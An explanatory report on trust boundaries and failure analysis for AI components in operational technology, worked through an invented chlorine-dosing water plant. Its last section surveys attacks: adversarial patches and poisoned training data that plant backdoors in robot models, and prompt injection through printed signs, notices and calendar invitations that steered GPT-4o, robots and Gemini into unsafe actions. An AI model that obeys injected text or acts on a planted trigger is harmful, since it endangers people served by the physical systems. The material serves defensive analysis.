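# Trust boundaries, fallbacks and failure modes for AI components that affect physical systems or decisions

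## AI components in physical systems and decisions: terms and an example plant

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as water works, power stations, refineries, railway signals and the heating of large buildings. Engineers contrast it with information technology (IT), the office computing that handles data. When IT fails, people mostly lose data or the use of a service, but when OT fails, a boiler may overheat or a town may drink badly treated water.

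For years, learned models in and around such systems have forecast demand or predicted when a machine will need repair. An AI component is a learned model and the software that runs it, working as part of a larger system. The component gives decision support when a person uses its output to make a decision and the system does not act on that output directly. Examples include a hospital model that suggests a dose to a doctor and a model that suggests a repair date to a plant engineer.

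Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes factories and power grids that are shifting AI from supporting work to process control. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial sites, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but survey figures are consistent with his account. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations surveyed by the SANS Institute, a security training body, have deployed or are piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the deployments already in operation, 26% can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% can.

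### Sensors, controllers and shutdown systems

A household thermostat is a simple control loop. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, and switches the boiler on or off. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the industrial version in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set-point, the value the process should hold, and works out a command for an actuator, which is the valve, switch or motor that does the physical work. The process changes and the loop repeats, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also nest, so that one loop supplies the set-point for another.

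The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a local industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. Operators watch the process and change set-points on displays called human-machine interfaces. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers readings from many controllers into one control room, and a database called a historian stores them.

For processes that are dangerous enough, engineers add a separate safety instrumented system, whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It does this with sensors, logic and actuators. A safe state is one in which the system does no harm, often only for a limited time. NIST explains that designers historically kept safety instrumented systems physically and logically apart from ordinary control so that a failure of one would not disable the other.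 Some newer products let the two communicate or put both in one device. Separation is particularly valuable when a plant uses AI, because a shutdown system that does not depend on a learned model still works when the model is wrong.

### The Purdue model, and where AI sits on it

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s that arranges a plant in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* places AI uses on those levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and they published it on 3 December 2025.

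| Level | What sits there | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator displays, SCADA | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
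| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and business systems | Language models and agents for business workflow; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

(Versions of the model differ at the bottom. Some keep level 0 for the physical process and put the sensors at level 1.)

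The agencies generally place predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This fits how engineers prefer to network a plant. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a level 4 office machine cannot connect directly to a level 1 controller.

But the table has no row for a cloud service that sends set-points to a controller, and the SANS survey suggests that such services are fairly common. Responsibility for them also tends to be split: one company supplies the AI platform, another hosts it, and a third makes the equipment it reaches. According to Help Net Security, the SANS report warns that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. The table shows where AI uses usually belong, and a particular plant may well be connected differently.

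The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents (software that uses such models to take actions on its own initiative). Owners may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation. It defines an "AI-enabled OT system" as any OT system or network with at least one AI component. According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and every action taken under it is voluntary.

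The December guidance matters mostly because little else exists. CISA and its partners observe that international AI standards broadly fit IT but not OT. NIST has begun a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, but Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, were still inviting contributions to it in April 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still lists the December guidance among current federal efforts. It also mentions that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Both terms refer to the same technologies in the order, so newer US documents on this subject may use the new one.

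### An invented water plant

The example plant is a hypothetical small waterworks that doses chlorine into a tank before the water goes out to a town.

The tank holds 2,000 m³, and water flows through it at 500 m³/h. The tank is well mixed, so the chlorine concentration is the same throughout and at the outlet. The incoming water has no chlorine of its own. Real chlorine decays over time, but we ignore that here to keep the calculations short.

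Write *C* for the chlorine concentration in the tank and *u* for the concentration that the pump adds to the incoming water, both in mg/L (the same as grams per cubic metre). Each hour 500*u* grams of chlorine enter and 500*C* grams leave. The balance is therefore

2,000 × d*C*/d*t* = 500 × (*u* − *C*), or d*C*/d*t* = (*u* − *C*) / 4,

with time in hours. The 4 is the tank's time constant, its volume divided by its flow. It sets how sluggishly the tank responds. After a change of dose, the outlet covers about 63% of the distance to its new value in 4 hours and about 95% in 12. If the pump goes from adding 1.0 mg/L to adding 1.5, the outlet stands at about 1.32 mg/L four hours later.

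In normal operation, the water at the outlet contains 1.0 mg/L of chlorine, which takes 500 grams of chlorine an hour. The plant's lower limit is 0.2 mg/L, below which disinfection becomes doubtful, and its upper limit is 4.0 mg/L, above which the water is not fit to send out. The pump can add up to 10 mg/L, which is enough to exceed the upper limit, so something other than the pump's capacity must protect the town from too much chlorine.

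A PLC runs the pump. It compares the measured chlorine with a target and adjusts the pump until the two agree. Four AI components surround it:

- A is an optimiser in the cloud. It sends the PLC its target.
- B is a model that estimates the chlorine concentration. The PLC uses B's estimate as the measurement.
- C is a language-model assistant. It summarises alarms for the operators and drafts changes to the control system.
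- D is a maintenance model. It reads data that the plant exports, and maintenance staff read its predictions.

### Four roles

The important property of each of these components is how its output is used. The output can have four uses: standing in for a measurement, serving as a command, advising a person, or changing the system's configuration and code.

Few people would say that B controls anything, since it only estimates a measurement, but an error in its estimate moves the pump as surely as a command would and leaves less trace. Suppose B's estimate is half the true concentration and the target is 1.0 mg/L. When the true concentration is 1.0 mg/L, the estimate is 0.5, so the PLC raises the dose until the estimate reaches 1.0. By then the true concentration is 2.0 mg/L. The PLC has worked as intended, and an operator's display that uses the same estimate shows 1.0.

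A issues commands, so its errors at least appear as explicit numbers at a known place. According to Help Net Security, an attacker who takes over such a command path could send a set-point beyond what the equipment can safely handle, or make a change faster than the process can absorb.

D only advises people. Its data flows out of the plant, and nothing flows back except through the maintenance staff, an arrangement the agencies favour. Any harm it causes is slow and indirect, such as when nobody services a pump because D's forecast looked fine. C's alarm summaries are also advice, but they can cause harm sooner. If C omits an alarm, the operator may fail to act when action is needed.

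C's other job, drafting control logic, belongs to the last role. A wrong estimate stops mattering once someone corrects the model, whereas a wrong line of control logic stays in the PLC until someone finds it, and it may have removed a limit that would have caught other errors. CISA and its partners expect vendors to sell more "intelligent devices" that use AI to engineer and modify control. In the example plant, C only drafts the logic and a person applies it, but C has more of this role in practice if that person doesn't really read the draft.

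The agencies use a coarser division, between "passive" AI systems that recommend and "active" ones that directly influence control, and they urge caution with active systems because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. This approach is sound, but B is easy to miss when applying it. B probably counts as active under the agencies' wording, yet an engineer who lists the plant's AI systems that send commands will include A and leave out B.

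The agencies go further on language models, writing that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. They cite reliability, because a language model can produce a plausible falsehood that an operator may then act on. This is the judgement of nine agencies, given in a table of risks. They support it with no experiment and don't specify how reliable a model would have to be for the judgement to no longer apply. More reliable models would weaken this argument but do less to address two other points in the same document: developers usually build randomness into a language model's answers, and AI systems may not meet the certification standards for safety equipment.

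The wording also leaves a gap around C. An assistant that summarises alarms makes no safety decision itself, so the sentence does not forbid it, but the operator who reads the summary may well make one.

### Faults, attacks and stopping safely

A fault is an unintended failure, such as a drifting sensor, a server crash, or a model that has become less accurate because the process has changed since its training. A compromise is an attacker's control or influence over a component's inputs, model, software or outputs.

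The standard defence against faults is duplication. If each of two sensors is out of action for one hour in a thousand, and they fail independently, both are out together for one hour in a million. That calculation no longer holds if an attacker can get into both sensors with one stolen password, and NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. An attacker can also choose the most harmful value and time, and send operators false readings to hide the change. A fault and a compromise can look identical to the PLC, since either drift or an intruder could produce an estimate of 0.5 mg/L. Checking whether a value is dangerous therefore works against both, while arguing that a value is very unlikely to occur works only against faults.

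CISA and its partners use "safety" only for physical safety, which means preventing equipment from harming people or property. "Security" means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. The two often support each other, and an attacker who breaches security may directly target safety. For example, Trisis, a malicious program from 2017, targeted a safety instrumented system.

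Safety and security can also conflict. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office but dangerous in a control room during an emergency. NIST says a security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) gives further reasons why office security methods transfer badly to OT. The equipment often runs continuously and stays in service for decades, and on many older systems a routine security test could interrupt the process.

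The remaining distinction is between fail-safe systems, which stop when something goes wrong, and fail-operational systems, which keep running in a reduced form. Stopping is suitable for a factory press, since a stationary press can't crush anyone, but not for an aircraft in flight. NIST describes reduced operation as a series of steps from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual operation. Sheh and Stanley list both graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the needs of critical infrastructure, and the December guidance calls for any AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control.

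The water plant shows why one plant can need both. If the chlorine is climbing towards 4.0 mg/L, stopping the pump is the right response. But water still flows through at 500 m³/h and carries the chlorine away, so the level then falls towards the lower limit. Stopping the water as well would keep bad water out of the pipes, but the town would have no water. And if there was too little chlorine to begin with, stopping the pump immediately makes the problem worse.

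## Tracing which AI outputs reach a machine or a decision

The role of an output describes only its first use. B's estimate goes to the PLC, but it also appears on the operators' display, and D may later learn from it. To find out which AI components could cause harm, an engineer has to follow every output until it moves something or influences someone's decision. The work has four steps:

1. List every AI component, including those inside products from vendors.
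2. List every consumer of each component's output: controllers, displays, databases, other models and people.
3. Follow the output from consumer to consumer until it reaches an actuator, a display, a configuration store (where a plant keeps its settings and control programs) or a person.
4. Mark each independent check on the way, meaning a check that shares no data source, model, host or credentials with the thing it checks.

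AI outputs sent to a display or configuration store usually go on to a person or a controller, so the engineer should record who reads the display and which controller loads the stored program.

### Listing the components

Many organisations don't manage to list their networked devices. The White House budget office told 22 US civilian agencies to do so by September 2024, covering both OT and the "internet of things" (everyday equipment with a network connection). *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that two years after that deadline 15 of the agencies had made a list, 11 were maintaining it, and 10 had recorded all the required details, such as software versions. Only seven had done all three.

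Some of the reasons are technical. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that officials at NASA, one of the seven, know of no tool that reliably tells IT, internet-of-things and OT devices apart. Tools that query devices can also disrupt sensitive ones. When the Department of Housing and Urban Development moved to a new asset system, it found more than 160 devices the old one had missed.

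GAO counted devices at federal agencies rather than AI components at waterworks. An AI inventory is probably harder to complete, because a model may have no device of its own. The example plant's PLC would appear on a device list, but B might appear only as one program on a server, and A runs on another company's machines.

Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that an industry coalition had responded to GAO's finding by asking CISA to make OT inventories and other protections mandatory for federal agencies. John Gallagher of Viakoo, a security vendor, objected that an inventory alone fixes nothing, since someone still has to update the devices on it. An inventory also doesn't show where the devices' outputs go, so the remaining steps have to establish that.

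AI inside vendor products is particularly easy to overlook. CISA and its partners say that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They advise owners to require vendors by contract to describe AI features, disclose where the models run, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the software inside a product. The agencies set the same minimum contents for an AI product's list as for any other software, so a list can meet the minimum without including the purpose of a model. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor which functions use a learned model and what each model's output can change.

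### Paths that are easy to miss

A's path to the pump is short and obvious, but many other paths don't look like commands at all.

If C leaves an alarm out of its summary, a data-flow diagram does not show the omission, so the engineer has to treat omissions as outputs too. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and that false alarms distract operators and can lead them into further errors. A full alarm list that reaches the operators without passing through C would provide an independent check.

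Maintenance forecasts have a similar problem that is easy to overlook. The agencies' own guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. That wastes money, but the opposite error is worse for safety. If the model wrongly predicts no failure, staff may postpone the service and the generator may break down. In the water plant, D can affect the chlorine in the same way.

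Controller code can reach a machine long after an AI component drafted it. A program that C drafted in March may sit in a configuration store until June, and once loaded onto the controller, it keeps running after the plant has switched C off. An engineer who looks only at live connections will not find this path.

Outputs can also return as training data. Suppose the historian stores B's estimates alongside real measurements, and engineers later use those records to train D or to retrain B. An error in B then becomes part of a new model, perhaps a year after someone corrected the original. The engineer should draw this path as an arrow from B through the historian to whichever model is trained on those records.

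Tracing outputs alone misses the paths that shared credentials create. D is outside the plant and only receives data. But if the server that exports this data has the same administrator password as the computer that programs the PLC, an intruder on that server can reach the pump. The simplest way to represent this is to treat all machines that share a credential as one machine.

Attackers can disrupt a physical system without sending a false reading or a bad set-point. GAO reports that attackers disrupted the water sector in July 2026 by changing passwords to disconnect PLCs. According to ExecutiveGov, the campaign led to boil-water notices and forced utilities into manual operation.

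### The test as a graph

The engineer can now draw a graph in which each component, controller, display, store, person and actuator is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another if the second uses what the first produces. The end points are the actuators and people's decisions. An influence path is a chain of arrows from an AI component to an end point.

An AI component is *consequential* if at least one path from it to an actuator or decision has no independent check.

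To test a component, the engineer deletes every arrow that carries a check independent of that component, then sees whether any path still leads to an end point. A computer can do this almost instantly, even for a large plant. The engineer must restore all the arrows before testing the next component, because a check may be independent of one component and not of another. For example, the PLC might reject a higher target from A whenever B's estimate is already high. This rule could be an independent check on A, but it doesn't check B, because it relies on B's estimate.

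The words "at least one" make the test strict. If ten paths lead from a component to the pump and nine have checks, the component is still consequential, because an attacker can choose the unchecked path. The test may seem harsh for random faults, since the nine checks probably prevent most accidents.

B is the best illustration of why the arrows should follow influence and not just commands. Suppose B reports *k* times the true concentration, and call the target *r*. The PLC adjusts the pump until the estimate equals the target, so *kC* = *r*, and the tank settles at *C* = *r*/*k*. When the concentration is steady, the tank's balance equation gives *u* = *C*. The pump therefore adds

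*u* = *r* / *k*.

A sets the target *r* and B sets the estimate *k*, so they have equal control over the pump. Halving B's estimate has the same effect on the dose as doubling A's target, but a check on targets would catch only the doubled target.

The table gives the result for all four components, using only what the plant has so far.

| Component | Output | Path | Independent check | Consequential? |
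|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chlorine target | A → PLC → pump | None | Yes |
| B | Chlorine estimate | B → PLC → pump | None | Yes |
| B | Same estimate, on display | B → display → operator's decision | None | Yes |
| C | Alarm summary | C → operator's decision | None, unless operators also see the full alarm list | Yes |
| C | Draft control logic | C → person who applies it → PLC → pump | Only if that person tests the draft without relying on C | Yes, until someone shows that this happens |
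| D | Maintenance forecast | D → maintenance staff's decision | None | Yes |

All four components are consequential, as expected for a plant that has no definite checks yet. The test doesn't rank them, so the size and speed of each effect need separate assessment. D's path takes weeks or months, for example, while A's takes hours. The result would change for D if staff serviced the pump every month regardless of its forecast. D's only path would then have an independent check, and D would no longer be consequential, assuming its server shares no credentials with the control system.

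### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of arrows that includes at least one arrow from every unchecked path. If every arrow in the set has a check, no component is consequential. The smallest cut sets are the useful ones, because each check costs money and needs maintenance.

Three checks can cover all six paths in the table, whereas checking each output as it leaves its component would take six. The paths from A, from B and from C's draft logic all end with the arrow from the PLC to the pump, so a single check there covers all three. Two more paths end in the operator's decision, where one check could cover both, such as a rule that operators consult a separate chlorine reading and the full alarm list before deciding. D's path needs its own check.

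Two checks would not be enough. The paths from A to the pump, from C's summary to the operator's decision and from D to the maintenance decision share no arrows, so each needs at least one check of its own. Menger's theorem states that, in any graph, the smallest number of arrows that must be cut to separate a set of starting points from a set of end points equals the largest number of paths between them that share no arrows.

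The check between the PLC and the pump must not use B's estimate, or it would accept B's errors. It must also sit outside the PLC, because C's draft logic can change the PLC's program and might remove a limit written there. A separate device that has its own chlorine sensor and can stop the pump would meet both requirements.

Small cut sets have a drawback. If three paths depend on one check and it fails, all three open at once. A plant may therefore want a second check on some paths even though the test doesn't ask for one. (In fault-tree analysis, an older safety method, "cut set" means a set of failures that together cause an accident. Readers of safety documents should find out which meaning the writer intends.)

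### Four kinds of unsafe control action

The graph shows that A can move the pump, but not which of A's messages would be dangerous. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying them. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then diagrams the control structure to show who commands what and what feedback comes back. The analyst then lists the commands that could be unsafe and works out what might cause each one.

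*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) draws the control structure in layers, with operations management at the top, then human operators, automated controllers and the physical process. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or a language-model agent. In the water plant, A therefore belongs among the automated controllers, one step above the PLC.

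Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Context matters because almost no command is dangerous all the time. In their main example, an aircraft's automatic brake command is right during landing and dangerous during take-off. They list four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

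- The controller doesn't give it when the system needs it.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them. An analyst can still miss a context in which a command is unsafe.

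A's only output is the chlorine target. The plant's two hazards are water leaving with more than 4.0 mg/L of chlorine (H-1) and water leaving with less than 0.2 mg/L (H-2). The table gives one example of each kind of unsafe action, with its hazard in brackets, as the handbook recommends.

| Kind | Example for A's target |
|---|---|
| Not given | A sends no target after the PLC restarts with an empty memory and treats the missing value as zero [H-2] |
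| Wrongly given | A sends a target of 10 mg/L during normal operation [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | After work on the pump, A sends "resume at 1.0" before "pause at 0", so the PLC keeps a target of 0 [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A sets a temporary target of 5.0 mg/L to restore chlorine quickly, and keeps it after the outlet has passed 4.0 [H-1] |

The temporary target shows why duration needs its own category. From a starting level of 0.1 mg/L, even the pump's full dose raises the outlet to only about 2.3 mg/L in the first hour, so the command is safe at first but becomes unsafe later. Checking each command only when it arrives would mean either rejecting a useful command or accepting a dangerous one.

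The missing target can cause harm even when nothing is broken. A may send a target only when it changes, and the PLC may treat an empty value as zero, both as designed, yet after a power cut the town gets water without chlorine. A search for faulty parts would miss such cases. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) states more generally that a loss can follow even when every component in the control loop operates properly.

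The graph test clears a component once all its paths have independent checks. But in STPA, Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard fails or is inadequate. Both methods are useful here because the graph shows where a check is missing, while the STPA table shows what the check must stop and what A's designers should prevent even if the check works.

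B's estimate would not appear in this kind of table because it is feedback, not a command. Leveson and Thomas separate the two by purpose. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the sensor's purpose is to report the temperature, not to cool the room. The analyst considers B in the last step of STPA, when a low estimate from B is one of the first answers to why the PLC might add too much chlorine. Leveson and Thomas therefore think that confusing a command with feedback usually does little damage, as long as the analyst completes that step.

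STPA-Sec, the security variant of STPA, starts from the vulnerable states a system can enter and the structure that allows them, whereas a conventional security analysis starts from threats (Young and Leveson, 2013, *Systems thinking for safety and security*). This suits AI components well because an engineer can conclude that a target of 10 mg/L is dangerous without knowing whether it came from an attacker with a stolen password or from a model error.

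Researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to frontier AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that STPA's steps fit engineered parts clearly but need reinterpretation for controllers that learn by trial and error. For A, listing the unsafe targets is fairly easy, since a target is a number with a known meaning, but explaining why a learned model would send an unsafe one is probably much harder.

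### What automated tools can do so far

Drawing all this by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, tested a tool on a hypothetical hospital gateway, a computer that connects bedside devices to a cloud service. The work was a course project at the University of Ottawa. The tool reads a formal model of the system and looks up each product in a US database of known vulnerabilities. It then predicts which attack techniques each vulnerability allows and recommends security controls. The gateway's nine components had 199 known vulnerabilities in total.

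The classifier trained to predict attack techniques reached a micro F1 of 0.757 but a macro F1 of only 0.383. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of right answers found, and a perfect score is 1. Micro F1 pools all predictions, so common techniques dominate it, while macro F1 gives each of the 105 techniques equal weight. The classifier did well on techniques with thousands of training examples but scored zero on more than ten rare ones. Many of its labels also came from automatically chaining public mappings, so the scores partly measure agreement with those mappings rather than with experts.

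Gemma-4 26B, a general language model, named a correct technique with its first guess for 51.8% of 419 vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited in practice, but its top five guesses covered only 35.4% of all the correct techniques.

These scores are for one step of the process. Radaideh and Khreis traced one famous flaw, Log4Shell, from start to finish, but they did not measure the accuracy of the whole chain. They claim the tool replaces days of expert work, but they leave a study with working analysts for future work. They also leave out the catalogue of attacks on industrial systems. A more basic problem for the water plant is that the tool starts from published vulnerabilities in named products. If the plant trained B itself, no database would list it. B can also give a wrong estimate without any software vulnerability.

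Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026), in *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk*, present ASTRAL, a tool for plants whose diagrams are incomplete or out of date. It gives a diagram to a language model that can read images and asks it to identify the components, data flows and trust boundaries. Further prompts turn these into attack paths and estimated probabilities. They ran it on a Ukrainian heating system that attackers had disrupted for two days, a medical system and a solar installation.

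The accuracy of ASTRAL's reconstructions is unknown because there were no correct answers to compare them with. For the medical system, ASTRAL found an average of 4.8 valid trust boundaries over ten runs. The average rose to 7.9 when the model's choice of words was made more random, and to 8.6 when a different setting made it less random. The paper suggests that randomness helps the model find more boundaries, but that can't explain the 8.6. The real system didn't change between runs, so at least some of these counts must be wrong.

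Huang and colleagues also asked another language model to grade the descriptions for coherence. In all three cases, it gave the highest grades to versions without ASTRAL's built-in rules, even though those versions failed to produce usable attack models. Coherence is evidently a poor guide to whether a description is useful. Fourteen practitioners from Huang's professional network saw a demonstration, got access to the tool and rated it 4.64 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.00 for trustworthiness. Their ratings suggest that such tools could be helpful, but they don't measure how many paths ASTRAL misses.

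The most serious error in the graph test is a missed path, because it can lead to clearing a component that is consequential. An engineer could reasonably use ASTRAL's output as a first draft of the graph, but someone still has to check the arrows, and the places without arrows, against the plant's firewall rules, account permissions and controller settings.

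## How AI components are compromised

The graph test shows which components could cause harm if an attacker controlled them, but not how the attacker would get control or how much they would have.

An attacker may be able to cause one wrong output, a standing bias, or any outputs they choose. Suppose B reports zero chlorine for one minute and the PLC responds by running the pump at its full 10 mg/L. The tank's balance equation gives a rise of (10 − 1)/4 = 2.25 mg/L per hour, so in one minute the concentration rises by only about 0.04 mg/L. A standing bias is worse because the tank has time to settle at the wrong level. With a target of 1.0 mg/L, the outlet ends up above the upper limit if B always reports less than a quarter of the true value, and below the lower limit if B always reports more than five times the true value. An attacker who can choose the outputs can cause either at any time.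 A vehicle has no equivalent of the tank to smooth out errors, so a single wrong command can cause a collision.

The table lists six points of entry.

| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Trace | What falls together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading input | A way to change what a sensor picks up, and usually some access to the model or a copy | Wrong outputs while the input lasts | Little, unless someone stores the sensor data | Components that use the same sensor |
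| Poisoned training data | A way to add or change training records | A standing bias, or hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | The altered records, which are hard to spot | Every model trained on those records |
| Altered model file | Permission to write where the file sits | The same, but more reliably | The file no longer matches the approved version | Every component that loads the file |
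| Prompt injection | A way to put text where a language model will read it | Wrong answers or actions, within the model's permissions | The text, unless the attacker removes it | Every tool the model can use |
| Host software | A software flaw or a stolen password | Free choice of outputs | Logs, which the intruder may be able to edit | Everything on the same machine |
| Supplier's service or update channel | Control of the supplier's systems, or of the customer's account | Free choice of outputs | Mostly on the supplier's side | Every customer of that service |

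### Misleading inputs

A model that handles thousands of ordinary images correctly can still fail on one that someone has altered to cause an error. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The alteration can be digital, such as a small change to the image data, or physical, such as a printed patch in front of the camera.

Recent physical tests mostly concern vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues placed a printed patch 18 cm square in view of a robot arm running OpenVLA, an openly available model. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58%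 to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

Designing such a patch took about 50 seconds on one high-end processor in simulated tests. Simple defences, such as compressing or blurring the camera images, hardly reduced the patch's effect. But the attacker needs some access to the model's inner workings, because the method uses the model's attention maps, which show how strongly it links each word to each part of the image.

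Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, needed less access. They used only the outputs of two VLA models, RDT and Pi0, to tune the pattern on a ball 6 cm across, which took about a week of computing. Across five tasks on a real two-armed robot, the ball cut average success from 43% to 18% for RDT and from 60% to 28% for Pi0. The paper's text reports drops of 81% and 82%, but those figures are the share of the simulated effect that carried over to the real robot. The paper does not give the number of physical trials.

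Neither team's physical results include an ordinary patch or ball for comparison, so some of the failures may come from clutter in the camera's view. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks with no patch, 39.5% with a plain patch, and 86% with a patch designed by an attacker without access to the model's internals. Clutter therefore explains part of the increase in failures, but probably not most of it.

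The same paper describes a demonstration on a real arm, which stopped when the researchers put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. The attack works only while the patch is in view, and removing the patch also removes most of the evidence.

The success of these attacks depends heavily on the model. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attack methods on three VLA models in simulation. One patch method made OpenVLA fail every time, but π0-fast only about 25% of the time. Results for OpenVLA may therefore overstate the danger to robots that use other models.

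Yang and colleagues tuned one ball to mislead two models with different designs, and it misled both. So an engineer who guards against misleading inputs by giving the same camera image to a second model can't assume the second model will be right.

### Poisoned training data and altered model files

Li and colleagues also tested poisoned training data by altering 4% of the demonstrations from which a robot model learned. This planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in which a certain object in view, combined with a certain word in the instruction, set off movements the attacker had chosen. On a real arm, with a blue cube as the object, the attacker's sequence succeeded in 50% of trials. The arm was supposed to put food on a plate in one version and throw it into a rubbish bin in another.

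In simulation, the attacker's sequence succeeded between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the model. An older kind of backdoor that only made the robot fail its task worked in at least 98% of simulated runs on average. Making a robot do something specific is evidently harder than making it fail, but failure can also be dangerous if the robot is holding something heavy.

An attacker who poisons data needs access only to the training records, not to the running system. In the water plant, someone who can write to the historian could bias the next version of B, and D as well if it learns from the same records. The bias remains after the intruder has gone. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model is meant to behave normally until the trigger appears.

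A trained model is stored as a file, so anyone who can write to the folder that holds it can replace it. An attacker can train and test the replacement before installing it, which makes the result more reliable than poisoning the training data. But replacement is easier to detect, because the owner can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, with that of the approved version. This check doesn't detect poisoning, because the approved version is itself the poisoned model.

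### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same input and can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in the data, and the model follows them as if its user had written them.

Early attacks on robots used direct requests. In 2024, RoboPAIR automated the search for requests that would get a robot with a language model to break its rules, and BadRobot showed such attacks on real robots. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes how researchers then extended the attacks to visible text, audio and false sensor reports. This made the attacks considerably more dangerous, because the attacker no longer had to be the person giving the robot its orders.

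In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how printed signs affect the commands that AI models give a small robotic vehicle. They put a second vehicle in its path, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, wrongly told the vehicle to proceed in about 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the second vehicle and 92.5% with a sign at the side. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the second vehicle and 42% with one at the side. These figures appear to count wrong commands given in response to photographs from the vehicle's camera, not collisions.

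GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that the vehicle could hit something, but still told it to go on because the sign suggested this was safe. In a separate simulation, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted a drone to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. The attacker has to know roughly what the robot will see and how its maker has instructed the model, but doesn't need access to the model's internals and can take the sign down afterwards.

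An injected instruction can cause harm even when the resulting action looks safe. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot that reads a notice that a nursing station is closed and takes medicine to a different one. A collision check would accept the safe route, but the medicine goes to the wrong place. Injected text changed the mission in 109 of 240 trials with two language models. The trials were preliminary and tested only the models' plans, without a robot or simulator. The same technique can change advice, such as a medical model's recommendation to a doctor.

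In the water plant, C is the component most exposed to prompt injection. If an outsider can get text into an alarm, a log or a supplier's document that C reads, C may leave out an alarm or draft harmful control logic. The attacker may not need to write a message. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who shapes network traffic so that a language model receives misleading evidence about it. The paper presents this as a threat to design against, not as an observed attack.

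### Calendar invitations that operated a home

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the clearest demonstration of prompt injection with physical effects. The researchers attacked Google's Gemini assistant, which can read a user's calendar and control devices in the home. They sent calendar invitations that made it open windows, switch on a boiler and turn on lights.

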